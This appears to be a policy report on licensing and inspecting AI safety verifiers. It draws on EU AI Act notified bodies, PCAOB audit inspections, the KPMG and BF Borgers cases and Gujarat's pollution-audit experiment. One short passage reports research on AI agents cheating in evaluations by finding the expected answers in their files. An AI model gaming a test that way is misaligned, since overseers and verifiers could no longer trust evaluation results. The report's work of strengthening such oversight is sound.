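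The EU's AI Act of 2024 also relies on notified bodies, but only for some of the AI systems it classes as "high-risk". Companies that provide hiring or credit-scoring systems check their own compliance. Biometric identification systems need an outside assessment mainly when the provider hasn't fully applied the EU's official technical standards. AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, needs an outside assessment if the law on that product already requires one.

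Articles 28 to 39 of the EU AI Act set out who supervises the notified bodies. Each member state must have a notifying authority, which can leave assessment and monitoring to the country's accreditation body. Article 28 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) prohibits conflicts of interest between the authority and the bodies it assesses, and the authority can't sell consultancy or the services those bodies provide. The officials who decide on an application can't be the ones who assessed it. The authority must also have an adequate number of competent staff, with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law, including fundamental rights. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so a country could claim that two people are enough.

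Notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess and of those providers' competitors, and must not help design, develop or market high-risk AI. They must also have liability insurance, permanent access to staff who understand the relevant types of AI and data, and enough in-house expertise to judge any work they subcontract.

A body applies with a list of the AI systems it wants to assess and any accreditation certificate it has. Once a country has notified it, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the notification rests on accreditation, or two months if it rests on other documents. The Act does not require a joint team to visit the applicant, which is surprising because joint assessments were Europe's main safeguard against one lenient country approving a bad certifier for all the others.

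The AI Act's surveillance rules are also weaker than the MDR's. Notified bodies must audit a provider's quality system periodically, and they "may" run additional tests on the AI systems they have certified. The old device law also used "may" for unannounced visits and tests, and TÜV Rheinland's experience shows how little that wording requires of a certifier. The AI Act gives assessors good access before certification, including to a provider's datasets and, where necessary, the trained model. But a provider could change the system after the assessment, and the Act sets no minimum number of surprise visits.

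The rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36* for certificates issued by a body that is later removed are almost identical to the MDR's, with the same periods of 10 days, three months and nine months. The authority must check for risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. When it has reason to doubt a notified body, it must investigate promptly and hear the body's side before deciding. Unlike the MDR, the article sets no limit on how long a suspension can last, so an authority reluctant to remove a body could leave it suspended indefinitely.

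The Commission can step in if a national authority is too lenient. Under Article 37, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it can demand the information behind a notification and ask the member state to correct the problem, if necessary by suspending or withdrawing the body's notification. If the member state doesn't act, the Commission can do so itself. The Commission can use this strong power only once something has raised doubts about the body, so without joint assessments it might learn of a problem late.

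### Waiting for the high-risk rules

The AI Act's provisions on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but certifiers have been slow to qualify. DEKRA, a German testing company, describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act, for biometric systems. BSI (2026) announced temporary accreditation for the same field on 24 March. The Dutch accreditation council accredited both companies, but neither can issue certificates under the Act until a member state notifies it. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and what each may assess.

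The slow start helped delay the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites late technical standards and the late creation of national conformity assessment systems among its reasons. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Biometric providers would otherwise have had to comply in August 2026.

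The delay gives governments time to notify more bodies before demand arrives, which did not happen under the MDR. But early applicants that hired AI specialists for August 2026 have to pay them for another 16 months before the law obliges any biometric provider to comply. Some might cut those teams, leaving the EU with fewer verifiers when the rules apply.

The July amendments also reduce paperwork. For example, a body that already certifies medical devices will be able to qualify under both laws with one application and one assessment, once the device law provides for this. Until 28 January 2028, existing product certifiers can assess the AI in the products they certify without a separate AI Act designation, if their national authority has checked them against some of the Act's requirements, including those on independence and expertise. They must apply for the full designation by that date.

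The temporary arrangement seems to end about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. If governments take as long to decide certifiers' applications as they did with the first one under the MDR, many certifiers could still be waiting when manufacturers need them. The introduction to the amending law describes the arrangement as lasting 18 months, but a certifier might argue that it can carry on while its application is pending, because Article 43 sets only a deadline for applying.

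The biggest limit on notified bodies for frontier AI is their remit, which covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission alone supervises compliance with the rules for those models, through its AI Office. A developer can therefore release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon without having a notified body examine it, though the developer must still meet the AI Act's separate duties for the most capable models.

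When a developer builds a high-risk system on its own model and the system needs an outside assessment, the July amendments make the AI Office responsible for the assessment and require the Commission to entrust the work to a notified body. In practice this probably means biometric systems, because the amendments leave AI in regulated products to national authorities. The developer pays the notified body directly, but the Commission assigns the work. California's agency suggested in November that the state might assign IVOs in a similar way.

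If the notified body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately. This is much faster than removing a designation and doesn't require the Commission to prove that the body is generally unfit. But the body keeps its designation and can continue certifying other companies' systems unless its national authority also acts or the Commission uses its power to challenge the body's competence.

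## How the United States inspects and bars company auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees American company auditors, inspects firms mainly by reading some of their finished audits to see whether the auditors did enough work to support their opinions. A European authority also samples a notified body's old files, but as one check among several.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, seven months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt. Enron had hidden its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Some of Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators began examining the company. Before the PCAOB, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another. The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission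 (SEC) appoints its five members, approves its budget and can overturn its decisions.

### From registration to a published finding

An accounting firm can't audit a listed company until it registers with the PCAOB. To register, it has to list its clients, fees and accountants, describe its quality controls and disclose legal proceedings against it. Little of this shows whether its audits are any good. But registration is compulsory and the PCAOB can revoke it, so it works as a licence that is easy to get, with most of the scrutiny coming later.

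Under federal law (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7214*), the PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. The *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, lists 11 firms in the yearly group at the end of 2020. The PCAOB can also carry out special inspections at any time, on its own initiative or at the SEC's request.

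Under the PCAOB's procedures for 2026, inspectors choose which audits to examine, and which parts of them, focusing on complicated accounts and areas where auditors often make mistakes. They pick the rest at random so that firms can't predict the choice. A firm that knows which audits will be inspected can rework its files beforehand. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired people from the PCAOB, obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection and reworked some of the files. In 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million to settle that case and another over cheating in training exams.

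The inspectors then read the working papers and interview the auditors, which takes from a few days to a few weeks, according to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*. If they think something is missing, they discuss it with the firm and may look at more documents. If they still think so, they send a written comment, which the firm can answer before the PCAOB decides what to publish.

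Suppose a company records $40 million of sales in the last week of the year, and the auditor's file contains only a manager's assurance that the goods were shipped. The audit would probably have a serious deficiency, even if every customer had received the goods, because the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB publishes such findings in Part I.A of the audit firm's inspection report, which identifies the company by a letter instead of its name. The report lists breaches of independence rules and lesser failings separately.

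A deficiency therefore doesn't mean that a company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors usually can't tell, because they see only the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures, not its books. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* says that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. These were presumably audits by the six largest firms, in which case inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 41 of them (13 per cent). The industry body's point is fair, but restatements are a weak test of the inspectors, because somebody has to discover an error before it can be corrected, and perhaps nobody looked for one.

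An AI licensing authority could partly avoid this limit with back-checks, whereas a PCAOB inspector can't go back and count last year's stock.

### A year to fix the firm

Inspectors also look at the firm itself, including how it promotes partners, accepts clients and monitors its own work. For example, they might find the same gap in six audits and trace it to a training course that leaves out the relevant procedure. The PCAOB puts that criticism in a confidential part of its report. If the firm fixes the problem to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months, the criticism stays confidential permanently. Otherwise, the PCAOB can publish it.

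In October 2011, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) published criticisms of Deloitte from a report it had issued in May 2008. Publication can hurt an audit firm because the directors who choose a company's auditor read these reports. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* covers interviews with more than 250 of these directors. They found trends in a firm's deficiencies and comparisons with its rivals particularly useful.

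Under this arrangement, clients may rely on a firm for a year or more without knowing about the problems the regulator has found. The case for a confidential period is stronger for AI verifiers, because publishing a gap in a verifier's biological tests would show attackers which models to try. But the authority would need to set a much shorter period, because developers change their models so often.

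### Staff, money and deficiency rates

In the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, George Botic, then its acting chair, gave a headcount of 864 for December 2025 and expected 817 a year later. The budget fell from $399.7 million in 2025 (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025) to $362.1 million in 2026. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further cut, which the SEC still has to approve.

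Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee, which the SEC (2026) set at $306.0 million for this year. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of it, and brokers and dealers pay the rest. Because accounting firms don't fund their inspector, the PCAOB avoids the conflict of interest that UKAS has when certifiers pay for their own assessments.

In 2025 inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits by 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Botic's figures imply that the PCAOB spent about $376 million that year, or roughly $480,000 per audit reviewed. Inspections cost less than that on average, because the money also pays for writing standards, investigating misconduct and inspecting the auditors of brokers.

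| Firms | Audits with a serious deficiency, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms that the PCAOB inspects yearly | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms that it inspects every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
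| All | 38% | 23% |

The smallest firms do much worse in inspections than the largest, yet the PCAOB visits them least often. This schedule is a sensible way to protect the most money, since the Big Four audit companies worth about 80 per cent of the American stock market, but it is less suited to finding bad auditors. Because inspectors deliberately pick difficult audits, the figures don't show how often auditors fail in general.

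### Whether inspection improves audits

More than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that these firms had been worse on average than those that stayed, judging by their inspection and peer review records and by how many had avoided review altogether. Clients of the firms that left then got stricter auditors, who were more likely to warn that a company might not survive.

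This suggests that an inspection regime can remove weak verifiers without revoking any licenses, because some leave when they learn that inspectors will read their files. But the 2002 law also raised the cost of auditing in other ways, so the study doesn't show that inspections caused the whole effect.

*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) comes closer to isolating the effect of inspections, and is about as near to an experiment as this subject allows. Some governments refused to let American inspectors examine audit firms on their territory, even though those firms audited companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a company might not survive, reported more weaknesses in companies' controls and allowed less manipulation of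 earnings. However, the countries that refused may have differed in other ways that affect audits.

Both studies measure quality indirectly, by what auditors reported. Nobody has similar records for AI verifiers, and building them would take years of published audits.

### What the PCAOB can do to a firm

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB can censure a firm, fine it, require training, limit its activities, or suspend or revoke its registration. It can also bar individual accountants. A single careless mistake allows only the lighter penalties, because the PCAOB must show intentional or reckless conduct, or repeated negligence, to suspend or revoke a registration.

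A firm can appeal to the SEC, and the penalty normally doesn't take effect until the SEC decides. The disciplinary hearings are also usually secret, so a firm that fights a case can keep signing audits without its clients knowing about the case. This protects firms from false accusations, but it also gives a guilty firm a reason to fight, since it can keep collecting fees during the delay.

Inspections seldom lead to enforcement action. Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports 37 completed enforcement actions in 2025, the fewest since 2021, compared with 780 audits sampled.

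### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 without any regulator deciding to close it. In March, federal prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. It had about 28,000 American employees and more than 2,000 listed clients, nearly all of them unconnected to Enron. Clients began leaving before the trial because a company that loses its auditor may be unable to file its accounts. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it had stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August.

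The SEC had to improvise, allowing Andersen clients that couldn't get an audit in time to file unaudited accounts and replace them with audited ones within 60 days. Many of Andersen's partners and staff joined rival firms, often taking their clients with them, so the country kept most of its auditing capacity, but the number of large firms fell from five to four.

In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then there was no audit firm left to restore. An AI verifier with four clients could collapse even faster, perhaps on a rumour that the authority was considering revoking its licence, and a successful appeal would come too late to save it.

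Prosecutors seem to have learned from this. Later in 2005, KPMG admitted helping clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. The Justice Department agreed not to take the firm to trial if it paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales cited the harm a conviction can do to innocent workers.

Companies had few alternatives to the four surviving firms. In *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that the four audited 98 per cent of listed companies with revenues above $1 billion. Of the large companies it surveyed, 82 per cent said they had three or fewer firms to choose from. An auditor has to be independent of its client, so a company that buys certain consulting services from one of the four can't also hire that firm as its auditor.

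### BF Borgers

On 3 May 2024 the SEC immediately and permanently barred BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, from auditing listed companies. They agreed to pay a combined $14 million. According to the SEC, the firm had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new work, and had recorded planning meetings that never happened. Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 clients included the firm's audits and reviews in more than 1,500 filings, and at least three quarters of those filings relied on work that broke the auditing standards.

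The fraud exposes a weakness in file inspection. An inspector sees what the auditor kept, so a firm that invents its papers can look better than an honest firm that forgot to write something down. Interviews help, because staff may give conflicting accounts of a planning meeting that never took place. The PCAOB had inspected BF Borgers and reported deficiencies in its audits, but the SEC was the regulator that removed the firm.

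The SEC's staff said companies could no longer file anything that relied on BF Borgers. Companies didn't have to refile past reports just because of the order, but they had to consider whether those reports needed correcting. An annual report normally includes the previous year's accounts too, so a new auditor often had to audit that year again. The SEC left most of the work of finding bad audits to the clients and their new auditors, whereas Europe's device law makes an authority responsible for finding bad certificates.

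Many clients had a quarterly report due on 15 May, 12 days after the order, and could get only five more days by giving notice that they would be late. Most were small companies, and they all needed a new auditor in the same two weeks. The obvious replacements were other small audit firms, but inspectors had found serious deficiencies in about half the audits they sampled from such firms that year.

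Still, the SEC could remove BF Borgers because other auditors existed. No comparable order against KPMG or Deloitte is easy to imagine.

### Punishing one of very few verifiers

If an authority removes one of several equally busy verifiers, the others have to take over its work. With five verifiers, the workload of each of the remaining four rises by 25 per cent. With three, it rises by half for each of the other two, and with two, it doubles for the one that remains. Frontier AI is likely to start with only two or three verifiers.

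A verifier can do this arithmetic too. Suppose Oxbow could save $2 million by cutting corners, would lose $30 million if it lost its licence, and has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. If it expected the authority to revoke, its expected loss would be $6 million, and it would have good reason to work properly. But if Oxbow were one of two verifiers and thought the authority would fail to revoke its licence four times out of five, its expected loss would fall to $1.2 million, and cutting corners would pay. A $15 million fine would deter it better if the authority imposed it every time it caught Oxbow, because the expected loss would be $3 million.

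Penalties that let an audit firm keep its clients therefore matter most when the firm is hardest to bar. American regulators have imposed several such penalties on large firms.

| Penalty | Effect on clients | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | None | The PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million in 2024 after staff cheated in training exams |
| Bar on an individual | Someone else runs the audit | In the same case it permanently barred the Dutch firm's former head of auditing |
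| Ban on new clients | Existing clients stay | In 2004 an SEC judge stopped EY from taking new listed clients for six months, over its business ties with a client |
| Removal | Every client needs a new auditor | BF Borgers, 2024 |

Some of these sanctions would not transfer well to frontier AI. A ban on new clients costs EY a lot, but it would barely affect a verifier whose market is five developers, three of which already employ it. A $25 million fine would bankrupt most evaluation groups, which would have the same effect as revocation, while a small enough fine might cost less than doing the work.

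Barring individuals looks more useful. It separates the people who did the bad work from those who didn't, which the prosecution of Andersen failed to do, and it keeps most of the specialists in the field. An authority could also make the verifier pay for a rival to repeat its doubtful assessments, which would both punish it and protect the public. Neither measure works when bad work is as widespread as it was at BF Borgers, so a government would still need a second verifier ready to take over.

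### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

Critics in Washington have tried both to abolish the PCAOB and to remake it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the clause. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a sceptical post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, traces the proposal to abolish the board to Project 2025, a conservative plan for government.

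There is a reasonable case for merging the PCAOB with the SEC. The SEC already appoints the board, approves its budget and brings its own cases against auditors, as it did against BF Borgers, so the two bodies partly duplicate each other's work. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, calls the PCAOB's fee a tax on public companies. He also complained, in a statement published by Mondo Visione, that the board had lacked a long-term strategic plan.

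The PCAOB's defenders reply that its work is specialised and cheap for what it protects. Crenshaw, in *Statement In Support Of The PCAOB's 2025 Budget*, written when she was an SEC commissioner, compared the $399 million budget with American capital markets worth about $120 trillion. That comes to about $3.30 for every $1 million. The comparison shows that the country can afford the PCAOB, but it would hold equally for a useless regulator with the same budget. The research on inspections is a better argument, though it supports inspections without showing that a separate body has to do them.

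The SEC has since changed the PCAOB without Congress. It can because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the law protected board members too strongly from dismissal, which left the SEC free to remove them at will. Erica Williams, the chair, left in July 2025 at Atkins's request. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) appointed Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at EY, as chairman, along with three new members. Only Botic remained from the old board. The 2026 budget also cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' by 42 per cent.

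Such turnover isn't new, as JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* points out, and the SEC under President Biden also removed a PCAOB chair. But it leaves the board with little independence from whoever runs the SEC. An AI licensing authority would be in the same position if a minister or governor could remove its head at will.

The new board wants inspectors to concentrate more on firms' quality controls, according to the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*. A faulty training course can spoil hundreds of audits, so fixing it may do more good than finding one more weak file. The danger is that inspectors approve procedures without looking hard enough at the work itself, as UKAS did at the BBA. At the same time, the board has proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate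 those controls, as Corso (2026) reported in June in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

The new strategy also directs investigators towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. They would spend less time on technical breaches, but they would not pursue a careless auditor until investors had lost money. A regulator that treated AI verifiers the same way would act only after a catastrophe.

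The CLS Blue Sky Blog post examines whether the largest firms' latest results are believable. Their deficiency rate fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024, then to 8 per cent in 2025, when the earlier trend would have given 14 to 17 per cent. EY's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent, with 64 audits sampled, and the post estimates a one in 6,000 probability of that happening by chance. This rules out chance only if inspectors chose a similar mix of audits in both years.

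A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report, and the board can then change it. According to the post, the board dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart this year, but gave all four the same date the year before. The post suggests that some firms may have got findings removed, but calls this speculation because the law keeps the drafts secret.

Some evidence points the other way. Bloomberg Law's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported that in September 2025, four months before the SEC appointed the new board, Botic said early results already showed fewer flaws and credited the firms' own efforts. But those results were preliminary, and the new board approved the final reports.

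Outsiders can't answer the question, and the firms' clients can answer it only if their auditors choose to show them the drafts. The PCAOB could mostly answer it by publishing, for each firm, how many findings the inspectors proposed and how many remained in the final report. An AI licensing authority could publish the same two numbers from its first year without revealing anything about a verifier's methods or a developer's models.

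## Could a state agency with few technical staff judge verifiers?

The PCAOB has more than 800 staff and can recruit from a large profession. California's Government Operations Agency has to judge AI verifiers without either advantage.

A verifier's work is hardest to judge when the verifier finds nothing. Suppose Oxbow, the hypothetical verifier, attacks a model 1,000 times and never gets useful help with a biological weapon. The model may be safe, or Oxbow's attacks may have been weak. To tell which, the agency has to know what a stronger attack would look like, and most people who know that already work in the small field of frontier AI evaluation. Judging an evaluation may therefore take the same scarce skill as doing one, in which case the government would still need to hire specialists even if it licensed verifiers.

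A failure that Oxbow does find is easier to check. Oxbow can hand over the prompts it used and the model's answer, and a biologist can judge whether the answer is dangerous without knowing how to attack a model.

### The agency's resources

SB 813 gave the agency this job without money, staff or the power to charge fees, and it sets no special pay for technical experts. The agency includes California's Department of Technology, which keeps an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state bodies use. The department's staff presumably know how to question a software supplier, but testing whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen takes very different skills.

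The auditor registry might eventually bring in some money. An early draft of AB 1405, archived by LegiPlex, would have put money the agency collected from auditors into a fund it could spend. But registration fees from a few dozen auditors would hardly pay for a technical team.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, has more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, CAISI, which is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

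| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Roughly $80–90 million a year, judging by published comparisons with the American centre |
| CAISSI | Less than a third of the British institute's total | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| Government Operations Agency, for SB 813 | No number set | No appropriation |

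The British institute evaluated more than 30 models in about two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). If 100 people worked on 15 models a year, each model would have taken nearly seven years of staff time. The actual figure is lower because the staff also do other research. Even so, a state team of five could not repeat evaluations this deep, so it would have to check small parts of verifiers' work.

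Recruiting the five would also be hard. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House hearing in July that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wants specialists to join government for "tours of duty". Representative Jay Obernolte thought the American centre needed about $100 million a year, five times what his own bill would authorise.

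Short tours of duty would suit California, since a specialist might accept lower pay for a year or two. But the specialist would then return to a field with few employers, most of them verifiers or developers. To avoid a repeat of the KPMG case, the agency would need strict rules about what former staff could do next.

### Which checks need AI expertise

The agency doesn't need the same skills for everything it has to check.

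| What the agency wants to know | Who could find out |
|---|---|
| Who funds Oxbow, and whether its staff own shares in its clients | An accountant or lawyer |
| Whether the people on its application exist and did the work | An investigator |
| Whether its files are complete and match its reports | A trained auditor |
| Whether it protects its access to unreleased models | A computer security specialist |
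| Whether it ran the tests it described and counted the results correctly | A software engineer and a statistician |
| Whether those tests would have found a dangerous capability | Someone skilled at attacking models, with a biologist for biological risks |
| Whether newer attacks have made its tests obsolete | The same specialists, who would have to keep up with the field |

The agency could remove a dishonest verifier without being able to evaluate an AI model. Its procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO must cover six matters. Three of them, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor documentation, take little knowledge of AI to investigate. Cybersecurity lapses require security specialists, who are much easier to hire than AI specialists. A failure to follow standards could be simple or difficult to prove, depending on how precise the standard is. Only doubts about an IVO's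 competence would regularly require AI specialists.

Even the simpler checks, such as those for conflicts of interest, take some care. Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier AI companies are in stock indices, so an auditor with an ordinary index fund may own a small part of a client. Former employees of private AI companies may hold shares they can't sell quickly. If Oxbow's best tester held such shares in a developer, the agency would have to decide whether she must stay off that developer's audits until she could sell them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also warns about firms that audit and advise the same client. Financial regulators have dealt with similar problems for decades, and the agency could adapt their rules.

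Reading files can also take more subject knowledge than it seems to. UKAS's assessors had this problem with the contract for the Grenfell panels. An official might read a signed note saying that Oxbow tested "with safeguards removed" and not realise that Oxbow had removed only one of several safeguards.

Checking verifiers' qualifications is a weak substitute for judging their work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and SB 813 calls for "sufficient technical expertise". The agency can confirm that a tester has a doctorate or spent three years at an AI company. But there is no established professional exam for attacking frontier models, as there is for accounting. A verifier whose staff had worked for impressive employers could satisfy the agency and still design poor tests.

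### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that a regulator can improve private auditors comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

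From 1996, Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a private audit every year. An auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and recertification every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. A factory that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

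Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), yet factories reported paying an average of 24,000. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator mostly ignored the reports because it thought they were inaccurate.

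The experiment covered all 473 factories eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 in a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and the factories could not replace them.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per factory from a central fund, which was enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
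- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per factory, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

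The engineering colleges held certificates for a different class of factory, so they never competed with the auditors they were checking.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
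| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | About 56% | About 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly at the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the new system. Some false reporting continued, and the last two rows show that auditors under the new system still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit.

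The factories also polluted less. About six months after the final audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system, a modest difference relative to how much readings vary. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close factories or disconnected them in more than 70 per cent of cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was under half the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

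The pollution result is less certain than the reporting result. A few factories in the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of those readings cuts the estimated improvement to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

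The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Back-checks would do little, for example, if a factory could still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

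### From smokestacks to safety claims

Gujarat's regulator could check its pollution auditors without being better at measuring pollution than they were, because engineering colleges took second readings and anyone could compare the two numbers. This is encouraging for an agency with few specialists, but it still requires someone who can take the second reading. Gujarat had colleges with the right equipment, and more audit firms volunteered for the new system than it could use, whereas frontier AI has no similar surplus of qualified testers.

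An AI test is also harder to repeat than a pollution reading. Engineers who sample the same chimney with the same instrument should get similar results, but the results of a test for dangerous capabilities depend partly on the testers' skill at drawing those capabilities out. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on recent models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. The documents may not reflect everything the centre did, but the difference suggests that two competent government teams can reach different findings on the same models.

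The model being tested can also distort the result. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISSI, has published the centre's research on cheating in evaluations of AI agents. An agent might find the expected answers in its files instead of doing the task. A state agency that only reran the same software would reproduce the error.

There is still little evidence on how often AI evaluators agree. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed measuring it. Until someone does, the agency can't easily tell whether a disagreement between Oxbow and a back-checker reflects bad work or normal variation between good teams.

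AI models are easier to back-check than factory emissions in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that Oxbow tested and a back-checker could examine that copy months later. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so a back-check ten days later measures something slightly different.

Oxbow's faults may also differ from those of Gujarat's auditors, many of whom apparently didn't take readings. Changing their incentives worked because they already knew how to do the job. Central payment and random assignment would help if Oxbow were softening its findings to keep a client, but not if its team were honest and had never learned the best ways to attack a model.

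The agency would need to redesign accuracy pay for AI verifiers. In Gujarat, a reading counted as accurate if it matched the back-check. An AI verifier paid for matching the back-checker would have reason to run only standard attacks, even though the most valuable verifier finds failures that everyone else missed. The agency could instead pay a bonus for failures that a back-checker confirms, but verifiers whose clients had safe models would then earn less, which is the weakness Bova and colleagues found in bounties.

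Random assignment also helps less when there are only a handful of clients. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which surely applies to frontier developers. California's November recommendations suggest that the state might assign IVOs to developers. SB 813 gives the agency no express power to order back-checks, but the agency could make consent to them a condition of designation, much as accreditors require certifiers to write access rights into their clients' contracts.

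Finally, accurate reports changed the factories' behaviour because the regulator could cut off their electricity. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected about 10 per cent of them at least once. SB 813 imposes no penalty on a developer whose verifier reports problems, so better verifiers alone might not make models much safer.

### Re-testing a sample of claims

The agency could use back-checks without repeating whole audits, because an audit report contains many separate, checkable statements. Oxbow might state that it tested version 4.2 of a model, that two people with laboratory experience wrote the prompts, that the safeguards were switched on, and that three of 1,000 attempts succeeded.

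If the verifier Oxbow misstates 10 per cent of its checkable claims, an agency that re-tests ten of them at random has a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one misstatement (1 − 0.9^10). Re-testing 29 raises the chance to 95 per cent. If Oxbow misstates only 2 per cent, re-testing 29 gives the agency a 44 per cent chance, and it would have to re-test 149 to reach 95 per cent.

Too few frontier audits take place each year for the agency to sample whole audits, but it can sample the claims within them. If Oxbow does four audits a year, each with 60 checkable claims, a sample of 29 claims is only about an eighth of the 240 available.

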